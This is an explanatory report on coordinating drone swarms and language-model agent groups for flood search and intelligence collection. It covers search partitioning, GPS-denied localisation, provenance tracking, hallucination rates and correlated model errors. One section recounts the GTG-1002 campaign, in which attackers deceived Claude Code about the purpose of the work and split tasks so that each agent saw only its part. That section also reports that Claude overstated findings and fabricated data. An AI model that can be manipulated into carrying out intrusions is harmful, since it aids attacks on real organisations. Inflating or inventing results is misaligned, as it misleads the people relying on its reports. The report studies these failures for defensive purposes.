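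*CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a harder case that matches the flood example in size. In one of its main simulations, ten drones had to deliver food or medicine to 30 places in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, each before a deadline. Their radios reached only 250 metres. A typical mission had about 15 contacts between pairs of drones, half of them lasting 12 seconds or less, so each drone was out of radio contact most of the time.

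Liu and Zhang tested teams of 6 to 16 drones. With standard methods that fixed the plan at the start, the drones completed 58 to 62 per cent of the tasks that a drone could have reached in time. Adding replanning during the flight to one of these methods raised the share by 12 percentage points. Liu and Zhang's own method added another 7, bringing the total to about 80 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from replanning during the flight, which does not depend on their algorithm.

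The method combines an auction with a loose partition. It penalizes places far from a drone's starting point, so each drone tends to stay in its own region even without contact. The software removes this penalty for an urgent task that no drone has claimed. It also stops other drones from taking over a task once the drone that claimed it is within 50 metres. As a result, the drones send more messages and do some unnecessary flying.

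Two gaps in the test matter for a flood. Liu and Zhang did not simulate drones that crash or run out of power. They also scattered the drones across the map at the start, and they acknowledge that the regions would overlap if all the drones started close together. An emergency service will often launch all ten from one car park, so it would probably have to give each drone an artificial starting point in its own part of the map.

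All of these drones and robots also knew where they had to go, but drones in a search have to find that out. For the flood, fixed strips therefore seem best for the first sweep, with a rule for redividing the map when a drone fails. Once there is a list of places to revisit, an auction can assign them.

### Searching without satellite navigation

Every method so far relies on the drones having accurate positions, which normally come from satellite navigation. Jamming or interference can block the signal. Suppose each flood drone could be up to 10 metres off course. Two neighbouring lanes could then be 20 metres too far apart, leaving an unphotographed strip that the map shows as searched. To rule this out, the planner would have to place the lanes 80 metres apart instead of 100, which would reduce the area the ten drones cover from 54 to 43 square kilometres an hour.

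Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance*, designed a search at sea for this situation. Open water has no landmarks, so the drones work out their positions from the coast outwards:

1. Three beacon drones hover near the shore, where they can fix their positions from features on land.
2. Fourteen search drones form two squads of seven. Each squad's leader heads for unsearched water in its own part of the map, using a Voronoi partition.
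3. The other six form a zigzag of triangles between the coast and the leader. Each measures its distance to drones closer to the shore and calculates its own position from theirs.
4. Each drone also calculates how wrong its position might be, and shares this figure. Errors can build up along the chain, because every drone relies on estimates that are already uncertain.
5. Ten times a second, each drone chooses a speed and direction that bring it closer to its target. It must stay at least 10 metres from every other drone and within 850 metres of its two assigned reference drones, with a margin for the possible error.
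6. The shared map marks a point as searched only if the drone would have seen it from every position within its margin of error.

The squads narrow their triangles from 60 to 45 degrees as the leader moves away from the coast. Narrower triangles reach further out to sea but give less accurate positions.

In a simulated area of 3 by 3 kilometres, the group covered everything in 221.1 seconds, with a typical position error of 0.45 metres. The drones flew faster than the flood drones and could see 400 metres ahead, so the time does not carry over to the flood. Yang and colleagues also adapted four existing methods for comparison:

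| Method | Time | Area covered | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' method | 221.1 s | 100% | 0.45 m |
| Same search plan, with one computer controlling all the drones | 220.2 s | 100% | 0.48 m |
| Followers placed to get the best position estimates | 264.6 s | 100% | 0.48 m |
| Predictive control with a wide safety margin | 274.7 s | 100% | 0.52 m |
| Followers keep a set distance from one another | Stopped at 700 s | 56% | 0.41 m |

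The group with the most accurate positions searched worst, because its followers stayed near the coast and held the leaders back. The centrally controlled group finished slightly sooner than Yang and colleagues' drones. Both used the same search plan, so the comparison shows that the drones can do the calculations themselves with almost no loss of speed, but not that the plan is better than others.

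Adding drones helped only up to a point. Ten drones in two squads of five covered 58 per cent of the area and then got stuck, because their chains were too short to reach the far side. Twenty-one drones finished just 1.4 seconds sooner than fourteen.

Yang and colleagues then ran 21 flight simulations under more realistic conditions, with wind, lost messages, faulty distance measurements and drifting beacons. In all of them, the drones reached full coverage without breaking the distance limits. Drifting beacons slowed the search to 299.3 seconds. A communication delay of 0.2 seconds raised the typical position error to 3.35 metres, and the true error exceeded the drones' own margin in nearly 6 per cent of measurements.

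They have not yet tested the system on real drones. The basic design also assumes a separate long-range data link across the whole search area, so it handles the loss of satellite navigation much better than the loss of radio contact. In the flood, the chain would also be too short. With links of at most 850 metres, even ten drones in a straight line would reach only 8.5 kilometres into an area 10 kilometres deep. The service would need fixed beacons on surviving buildings or high ground inside the flooded area.

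### What drone groups in the field do

Published accounts of drone groups in war describe much less coordination than these simulations show. Most of what follows comes from *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist in The Straits Times. The article relies partly on manufacturers' claims.

In Gaza in 2021, Israel's armed forces used what the article calls the first combat drone swarm to find groups that were firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drones divided the search among themselves or flew at the same time under central direction.

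Pasika, software from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones fly to a chosen area by themselves and circle there while communicating by radio. They wait for instructions from an operator, who also identifies the targets. The software saves labour by handling navigation and flight planning, but the drones do not decide together where to look.

Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with three drones under one operator. One drone scouted, and the other two responded to what the operator found with it. The roles were set in advance, and the scout did all the searching. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, but the number alone does not show how much they coordinated.

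The Russian V2U uses very simple coordination. Each drone's wings are a different colour, which shows its place in an order of priority. A drone watches the one before it and takes over if that one fails. This needs no radio link, and each drone reacts only to what it can see, as in a swarm in the strict sense. But the order is fixed beforehand, and a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may act too early and lead those behind it into the same mistake.

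Sweden's system is closer to the flood example. In a demonstration video from January 2025, ten quadcopters fly over a forest and send pictures to people on the ground. According to Gosselin-Malo, one operator can assign tasks to one or more groups of drones, for instance from a mobile phone. Saab, which helped develop the control software, told her that the drones in a group can carry different sensors. The video doesn't show how the drones divide an area or what they do when one fails.

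Some Ukrainian analysts think that mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, according to The Straits Times. The main obstacle is extending the mesh network, in which drones pass on one another's messages, to larger groups. Reports of attacks with 300 to 400 drones in March 2026 do not contradict this, because hundreds of drones can fly at once with hundreds of operators.

### Signs that a search is going wrong

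The duty officer can detect most coordination failures from the flight logs, without knowing which algorithm the drones use.

The officer can detect duplicated coverage by comparing the total area flown with the area the map shows as photographed by at least one drone. After an hour, the ten flood drones have flown 54 square kilometres. If the map shows only 42, they are doing no better than a random search, and a lower figure means they are bunching together. A common cause of duplication is a lost report that a place is finished. In Lott and Honary's simulation, robots that missed such a report could visit the same place again.

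Gaps are harder to see, because a map of assigned areas can look complete even when a strip has no working drone. The map should show where the cameras actually pointed, with a margin for position errors, and when a drone last photographed each square. The service can then set a maximum age for the photographs. Engineers can write this limit as a formal mission specification and check it automatically.

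Oscillating assignments occur when drones repeatedly take the same task from one another. For example, one drone has flown most of the way to a village when it comes into range of another with a slightly better bid. The first drone turns back, and the second later loses the village to a third. Liu and Zhang attribute this to rules that compare only the current bids and ignore the distance already flown. They count how often each task changes hands and how much flying is wasted, and an emergency service could log both figures. If these rise, a drone should keep its task unless another can get there much sooner.

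A group can also split in two when the link between its halves breaks. Each half may then treat the other five drones as lost and start searching their areas. If the halves plan independently, they will cover about 47 per cent of the flood area in an hour, instead of 54. If both start at the same end and follow the same route, they will cover only 27 per cent. When several drones go silent at once, they are more likely to have lost a link than to have crashed together.

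Waiting for silent drones to return is also risky, because they may really be gone. With fixed strips, a drone can limit both risks by starting a silent neighbour's strip at the end the neighbour would have reached last. If the neighbour is still flying, the two will meet without having searched the same ground twice.

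## Collecting from documents and networks with language-model agents

Photographs from the drones can show the duty officer a school surrounded by water, but not how many people are inside or whether any of them are ill. A public post or an emergency report may contain that information, and the reading agents have to find it. As the agents pass their findings from one to the next, a true statement can become false even if no agent invents anything.

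### One question and five kinds of agent

Suppose the duty officer asks who is still in the school and whether anyone there needs medical help. A collecting group could handle the question like this:

1. An orchestrator splits it into parts, such as how many people are in the building, whether anyone is ill and whether a boat can reach the door.
2. Collectors search public posts, emergency reports and the council's website for each part.
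3. An extractor turns each relevant passage into a claim and records its provenance, meaning where the claim came from and which agents it passed through.
4. A verifier compares each claim with its source and looks for other evidence.
5. A writer combines the claims into a short answer for the officer.

One agent can do several of these jobs. In the flood, each of the twenty reading agents both collects and extracts.

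At 14:10 a woman posts that she rang her mother at the school at 12:30. She writes that about 40 people were there and that one of them was running out of insulin. The post could change on its way to the officer as follows:

| Agent | What it passes on | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | About 40 people at the school, one short of insulin, 14:10 | The news came by telephone and is 1 hour 40 minutes older than the post |
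| Extractor | School, 40 people, 14:10 | The word "about", and the insulin, because the form has no field for medical needs |
| Verifier | Number and time match the post | Nobody has contacted the school |
| Writer | 40 people confirmed at the school at 14:10 | The post itself and any sign of doubt |

Each change is small, but the officer ends up with a firm number for the wrong time and never hears about the insulin.

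Information also gets lost on the way from the orchestrator to the collectors. A collector instructed only to count people may skip a post about a blocked road to the school. If it returns nothing, it may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, or the council's website may have failed to load. The writer cannot tell which happened unless the collector records its unsuccessful searches.

*LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of handing over work. Agents can pass on a full log of their actions, messages and reasoning, or only their final results. A full log would preserve the telephone call and its time, but long logs fill the next agent's context window. A practical compromise is to pass on a short claim with a link to a saved copy of the post, so that any later agent, or the officer, can read the original.

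### A coordinator with two specialists

Renney and colleagues describe a prototype of such a group for the security division of a large British telecommunications company. The division employs dozens of analysts to follow cyber threats, including newly published vulnerabilities (software faults that an attacker could exploit). The number published each year rose from a few thousand in 2016 to more than 46,000 in 2025.

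An analyst types a question about a vulnerability into a chatbot, and a coordinator calls one or both of two specialist agents, depending on what the question needs. The "cellular agent" searches written threat reports for passages close in meaning to the question. Software represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers, and returns the nearest matches. The "vulnerability agent" writes a database query to retrieve the vulnerability's standard severity score.

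If the vulnerability agent looks up the wrong fault, an analyst can spot the mistake by reading the query. The cellular agent's mistakes are harder to spot. Unless someone has set a minimum similarity, its search by meaning returns the nearest passages even when none of them answers the question, so a passage about a related fault can look like an answer.

Renney and colleagues evaluated this prototype only by asking people at the company for feedback. The feedback was very positive, and the head of information security planned to investigate the approach further. But the feedback does not show how often the answers were right, how often the coordinator chose the wrong agent or how much time the analysts saved. It also does not show that the job needed more than one agent. Renney and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's performance often declines once it has more than 8 to 12 tools, but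 one agent could easily have handled these two sources.

Three of the four researchers work for Kaze, a consultancy. They tested another of their systems, which drafts replies to a utility company's customers, somewhat more thoroughly, though the test was still very small. Three people rated its answers to 24 real emails, and the average ratings for correctness and for grounding in the source material were both above 3 out of 5. All three systems in the paper reached the prototype stage within two weeks, so a working demonstration does not show a buyer that a system has been tested much.

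### How often a collecting system invents things

Palmieri and colleagues found only one measurement of hallucination in a complete system among their 74 studies. That figure slightly exaggerates the gap, because 14 of the studies are about unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing, and the researchers checked 48 in detail for such a measurement. One in 48 is still very few, but they chose the studies by expert judgement, so another team might assemble a different set.

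Allam's system, the only one measured, used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The system had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, factual accuracy of 92 per cent and citation accuracy of 96 per cent. It failed to complete 11 per cent of its tasks.

These results came from favourable conditions, because Allam built the document collection specially for the system. The test data are private, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. If the flood agents produced 400 claims with the same hallucination rate, 16 of them would have no support in any source, and a reader could not tell which ones from the list. Posts written in a hurry during a flood are much messier than a curated collection, so the real number would probably be higher.

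An agent can also accurately report a source that is wrong. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study of 1.96 million tweets from 48 communities of open-source investigators that found a misinformation rate of 9 per cent. If this rate and Allam's both applied to the flood, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 13 in every 100 claims would be false or unsupported. This figure is only an illustration, because none of the studies in the survey measured both kinds of error together.

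Some false sources are deliberate. In another of the studies, Ranade and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write fake reports on cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fake reports true about as often as the genuine ones, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so forgeries have probably become harder to spot. Even so, researchers had tested the agentic systems in the survey only on material they assumed to be genuine.

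Research on checking does not make up for this. Of the six studies mainly about verification, only two offer a technical method, Allam's and Verify-and-Edit. Verify-and-Edit splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, looks up evidence for each and rewrites those that fail. It improved accuracy by 4.5 and 5.9 per cent on two tests of general knowledge, but its developers did not test it on intelligence work. Five studies dealt mainly with reporting and four with human review. None of the studies of agentic systems tested whether human overseers caught the agents' mistakes. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that, for now, models should help with collection and sorting, while analysts remain responsible for verification, reports and decisions.

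Extraction results depend heavily on the material. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the system finds). In a study by Shafee and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1 at identifying which tweets concerned cybersecurity. But seven chatbots scored about 25 per cent below specialised models at picking out specific details, such as the names of malicious programs.

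A newer system did much better on personal information. In *Social-HUMINT*, agents extracted facts from real participants' public data with an F1 score of 97.3 per cent. Their inferences about characteristics the participants had not stated scored 4.73 out of 5. These results do not show that newer agents have solved the harder problem of extracting facts from tweets about attacks, because social media profiles often label a person's employer and job, while such tweets rarely label anything. A commissioner should ask for results on the kind of text the agents will read.

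### A multiple-choice test and a test of real work

GPT-4o beat the human experts on the multiple-choice test in the survey, but that did not show it could do an analyst's job. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test, based on the daily work of security analysts at Microsoft.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini and two models with extra training on security data. All four are now old, so the differences between the tasks are more useful than the scores themselves:

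| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting articles | Relevant articles accepted | 99% | 91% |
| Selecting articles | Accepted articles that were relevant | 36% | 40% |
| Searching further | Pages per incident with new information | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Extracting technical traces of an attack | Answers that were correct | 82% | 85% |
| Identifying the attackers' methods | Answers that were correct | 28% | 35% |
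| Identifying the attackers' methods | Correct methods found | 23% | 18% |
| Describing the attacker | Accuracy, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Explaining the cause | Accuracy, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

In the selection task, GPT-4o missed almost no relevant articles, but it accepted nearly two irrelevant articles for every relevant one. This is tolerable for a first filter if a person or another agent has time to sort the accepted articles. Giving GPT-4o the whole article instead of a short description more than tripled the number of tokens and lowered the share of accepted articles that were relevant to 30 per cent.

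Extra training on security data cut the average number of useful pages GPT-4o found per incident from 3.5 to 0.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trained models searched less because they already contained more information about the incidents. This is a serious drawback for intelligence work, since a claim from a model's memory has no source to check.

One of the errors they describe would also get past a verifier that only checked whether a string appeared in the source article. A model found a string of characters that identified a version of some computer code and reported it as the fingerprint of a malicious file, which is a similar-looking string.

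Chen and colleagues judge the models less harshly than the survey does. They consider the models' explanations of how an incident happened acceptable, but their descriptions of who was responsible too thin. Articles often state the cause directly, while identifying an attacker usually requires combining evidence from several places. The models were also worse at citing sources when they described attackers, with o3-mini scoring 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 when it explained causes.

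Another language model scored these written descriptions. Chen and colleagues adjusted its instructions over two rounds, using about 100 articles, until it agreed with human experts more than 95 per cent of the time. Its scores therefore reasonably approximate the experts' opinion on this material, but might not on other subjects.

The company now uses a system called the Threat Research Agent, in which a model searches, filters the results and drafts a report with citations. The system checks technical details against outside databases such as VirusTotal, which holds information on malicious files and web addresses. Analysts then correct the draft, and the developers use these corrections to improve later drafts.

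### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Spies who use AI agents also have to deal with findings the agents invent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

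The attackers' software worked like a group of collecting agents under an orchestrator. The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work, and each agent saw only its own part. An agent that knows only its own task is less likely to recognise that the whole operation is harmful, so its limited knowledge is a safety problem as well as a source of poor answers.

People chose the targets and built the software that ran the agents. They also decided when the agents could go from examining a network to breaking into it, when the agents could use stolen passwords, and which data to take and keep. The agents examined the networks, carried out the approved intrusions, sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence, and documented their work.

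Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, people spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing and approving work that had taken the agents 2 to 6 hours. In a shorter post on the campaign, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target.

According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't give a rate for either kind of error, so nobody can compare them with Allam's 4 per cent.

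Details of the campaign also changed between accounts. Anthropic's shorter post mentioned occasional hallucinations but left out the frequent overstatement. It also originally gave the agents' speed as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* then greatly overstated the attackers' success by reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had said only that it targeted about 30.

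CyberScoop also interviewed Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. He said the hardest part was building the software around Claude, which people did. Claude had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before it could go further. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. By his account, the agents let a few skilled operators do much more but did not replace them.

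Several outsiders doubted the report or its importance. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no technical traces for defenders to look for, and said that existing tools could already do what it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks. But she noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were.

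A commentary in SC Media pointed out that only 10 to 17 per cent of the targets were compromised, which could mean that their defences worked or that the agents were not very good. It also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group as Chinese, and that no government had publicly confirmed the identification. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice them. She suggested that they may have wanted publicity.

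Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him telling a US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want regulation to favour them.

Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models as powerful, and outsiders cannot check its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent. The company based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the activity. This evidence can show that nobody directed each step by hand, but not how much the result depended on the people who built the software and reviewed the findings. The admission that Claude overstated and invented findings is more credible, because it makes the product look worse. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models produce plausible but wrong technical details.

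### What to require of a collecting group

A commissioner should require a source for every claim in the final answer. The record for each claim should contain the exact passage, a link, a saved copy, the times of the event and of publication, and the agents that handled the claim. The copy is important because people edit and delete posts. Palmieri and colleagues found no study that had kept copies of its sources.

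The service can test this by having a person open the sources of a random sample of claims. The sample has to be fairly large. If the reviewer checks 50 claims and finds support for all of them, the true rate of unsupported claims could still be almost 6 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). To rule out a rate of 4 per cent or more, the reviewer would have to check 74 claims and find support for every one.

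A claim can match its source and still be untrue, so the commissioner should also require an independent check of any claim that could change a decision. An orchestrator or a second agent can catch a misreading by rereading the post, but it cannot tell from the post whether the woman's mother was right about the insulin. A telephone call to the school could establish that. A drone photograph could confirm the water level at the door, and a suspicious file could be checked against a database that does not depend on the article. Nobody has time to check every claim this way, so the officer should decide in advance which kinds need it, such as reports of medical emergencies.

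Finally, the group needs a rule for when to stop searching. The analysts in Chen and colleagues' study stop when further searches add nothing substantial. Agents need a more exact rule, such as stopping after three searches in a row without a new claim or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. They should state in their answer which limit ended the search and which parts of the question remain open, because finding no reports of illness does not mean everyone is well.

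The stop rule should cover permission as well as time. An agent should stop and ask before it enters a system that requires a login, contacts someone or collects personal details that the law or its instructions don't clearly allow. The software should enforce this by withholding access until a person approves, since an agent may misread a written instruction.

With these requirements in place, the agents would tell the officer that a relative had telephoned at 12:30 to say that about 40 people were inside the school and one was running out of insulin. They would add that nobody had yet confirmed this with the school and that they had found nothing about access by boat. The officer could then ring the school before deciding whether to send a boat with insulin.

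## Combining reports without counting the same evidence twice

Suppose three reading agents each report that people are trapped in a flooded block of flats. The duty officer has strong evidence if the agents read three posts by three witnesses, but only one post's worth if they all read the same one, and the list on the screen looks the same in both cases. Engineers call combining several reports into one estimate "fusion". Double counting, or treating one piece of evidence as several, can make the estimate badly wrong.

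### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose half of the buildings with people trapped inside get a post saying so, and one in twenty of the other buildings get such a post by mistake. The ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10.

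Suppose also that crews in earlier floods found people trapped in 1 per cent of similar buildings. The officer's starting odds are 1 to 99, and one report raises them to 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. The probability stays low because buildings with nobody trapped are so common that they account for most of the posts. Out of 1,000 buildings, the ten with people trapped produce five posts, while the other 990 produce about 50.

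A second independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50 per cent. A third raises them to 1,000 to 99, or 91 per cent.

### When reports share a source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that, whatever the truth about the building, one report makes the others no more likely. In general, the ratio for a second report has to allow for the first:

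ratio for report 2 = P(report 2 | claim true, report 1) ÷ P(report 2 | claim false, report 1)

P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". If the second agent reads the same post as the first, it will report trapped people whether or not there are any. Both probabilities are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same applies to the third agent, so the right answer is still 9 per cent. An officer who treated the three reports as independent and multiplied their ratios would overstate the danger tenfold.

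Overconfidence can grow without limit when agents exchange conclusions. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this circular reasoning in connected robots that keep exchanging estimates and combining them as if they were independent. For example, two drones each locate a raft with a typical error of 10 metres. They average their estimates and correctly calculate a typical error of 7.1 metres. If they then exchange and combine these averages, each calculates an error of 5 metres. After ten exchanges, each calculates 0.3 metres, although neither has taken another photograph and the real error is still 7.1 metres.

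### Tracking provenance

The exact remedy is to find out where each report came from and count each origin once:

new odds = old odds × ratio for origin 1 × ratio for origin 2 × …

If every claim carries the provenance record that the collecting agents made, ordinary software can group the claims by original post. It should put reposts, screenshots and news articles that quote the post in the same group.

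| What the three agents read | Separate origins | Chance that people are trapped |
|---|---|---|
| The same post | 1 | 9% |
| Two posts, one of them read twice | 2 | 50% |
| Three posts by separate witnesses | 3 | 91% |

Agents should pass on evidence rather than their updated probabilities. If one agent reports "50 per cent" and another updates that figure using the likelihood ratio for a post the first agent has already used, the post counts twice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) similarly advises that sensors should, where possible, exchange only the new information in each measurement, since a complete estimate may already contain data from the receiver.

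Provenance tracking requires storage, and every agent must keep the record intact, because a single agent that drops it breaks the chain. Tracking also covers only what happens after someone writes a post. Two women may each telephone the same neighbour and then post that people are trapped, and the software will find no link between them. An agent can look for signs of a shared source, such as an identical unusual detail, but it will miss some cases.

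### Covariance intersection for sensor estimates

Drones often cannot trace everything that went into an estimate. As *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) points out, large networks of sensors generally cannot calculate how all their estimates depend on one another. Covariance intersection combines estimates safely without knowing these dependencies.

It uses the variance of each estimate, which is the square of its typical error. If estimates A and B are independent, the variance v of the best combination is given by:

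1/v = 1/v_A + 1/v_B

Covariance intersection gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

1/v = w/v_A + (1 − w)/v_B

The software chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes the result most precise. It also uses the weights to combine the positions x_A and x_B:

x = v × (w × x_A/v_A + (1 − w) × x_B/v_B)

The weights prevent double counting. If both estimates contain the same measurement, it enters the result with weight w from one estimate and 1 − w from the other, so it counts once in total.

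*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example of two estimates, each with variance 1. Combining them as if they were independent gives a variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1, because the second estimate might be a copy of the first. For a single number, the method therefore never gives a lower variance than the more precise of the two estimates.

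Covariance intersection is more useful for a position on a map. Each variance becomes a covariance matrix P, a small table that also records how errors in different directions are related, and the rule becomes P⁻¹ = w P_A⁻¹ + (1 − w) P_B⁻¹. Suppose one drone locates a raft to within 5 metres east to west but only 20 metres north to south, and another drone does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a typical error of 6.9 metres in both directions. If the drones' errors were known to be independent, combining the reports would give a typical error of 4.9 metres.

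The result never overstates its precision, provided that no drone understates its own error. However, the method can greatly overestimate the error, as in an example from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016). A rescue service that has time to test its drones can measure the correlation and recover some of the lost precision. It can also photograph landmarks at known positions and compare the drones' real errors with their reported ones. If the real errors are persistently larger, the drones' error estimates probably leave out a shared source of error or a timing fault.

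### The effective number of reports

Reports in words have no covariance matrix, but agents that answer the same yes-or-no question have a measurable tendency to be wrong together. If n agents have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth this many independent agents:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of an effective number of answers to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, in which people from the same cluster tend to be alike. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the number from the variance of an average. If each answer has variance v, the average of n independent answers has variance v/n. A correlation of ρ between agents' answers adds a shared term for every pair of agents, which raises the variance to v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.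 The effective number is how many independent answers would give an average with the same variance.

Twenty reports with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as only 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, independent reports. A hundred would count as 1.98, and the total can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2, however many agents report. If the correlation fell to 0.1, twenty reports would count as 6.9, so an emergency service gains much more from agents that err differently than from additional copies.

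The effective number also works as a rough correction in Bayes' rule. If all twenty agents report trapped people and each report has a ratio of 10, multiplying the ratios makes the claim practically certain. With 1.9 effective reports, the combined ratio is 10 to the power of 1.9, or about 80, and the chance that people are trapped is 45 per cent. This correction is exact for measurements with bell-shaped, equally correlated errors, but only approximate for yes-or-no reports.

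Measuring the correlation requires a set of cases with known answers. Accurate agents agree because they are right, so counting all their agreement as dependence overstates the correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to only 1.6 independent evaluations, but it uses the spread of votes over all the packages. Some of the agreement it counts as dependence probably came from the models correctly recognising the same packages.

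### Why agents make the same mistakes

Twenty copies of one model learned from the same text and have the same internal settings. If someone posts "we're all out", meaning that they have run out of water, one copy may take it to mean that everyone has left the building. The other nineteen are likely to misread it too. Randomness in the model changes the wording of an answer more than the interpretation.

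Models from different companies also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A simulated panel of independent models with the same individual error rates was right about 94 per cent of the time.

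When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the questions. Independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. The duty officer should therefore put much less trust in a unanimous list of reports than it seems to deserve. People share errors too, but Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

Very large panels do not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models answering similar questions were worth about two votes when scored only on whether each answer was right or wrong. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how well it reproduced the range of human opinion.

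Using better models does not prevent shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less often than the best single model, which was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

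Spiro (2026) reports a very different figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. When older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would then have perfectly correlated errors, so part of the 0.77 comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

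### What mixed models and debate can repair

Using different models helps in some tests. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with different models and roles outperformed sixteen identical ones.

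Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) mixed small models in debates and found no substantial improvement over the best group of identical models.

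A buyer should therefore choose models by testing which questions they get wrong. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The new panels were 25 to 56 per cent more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The replacements were individually weaker but shared fewer mistakes with the rest of the panel.

Comparing how models write may also help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran the outputs of 38 models through a file-compression program. Texts that follow similar patterns compress better together. The pairs of models least alike by this measure shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the pairs most alike. Comparing only the meaning of their answers did not reveal this difference. But the link was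 modest, and it was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks.

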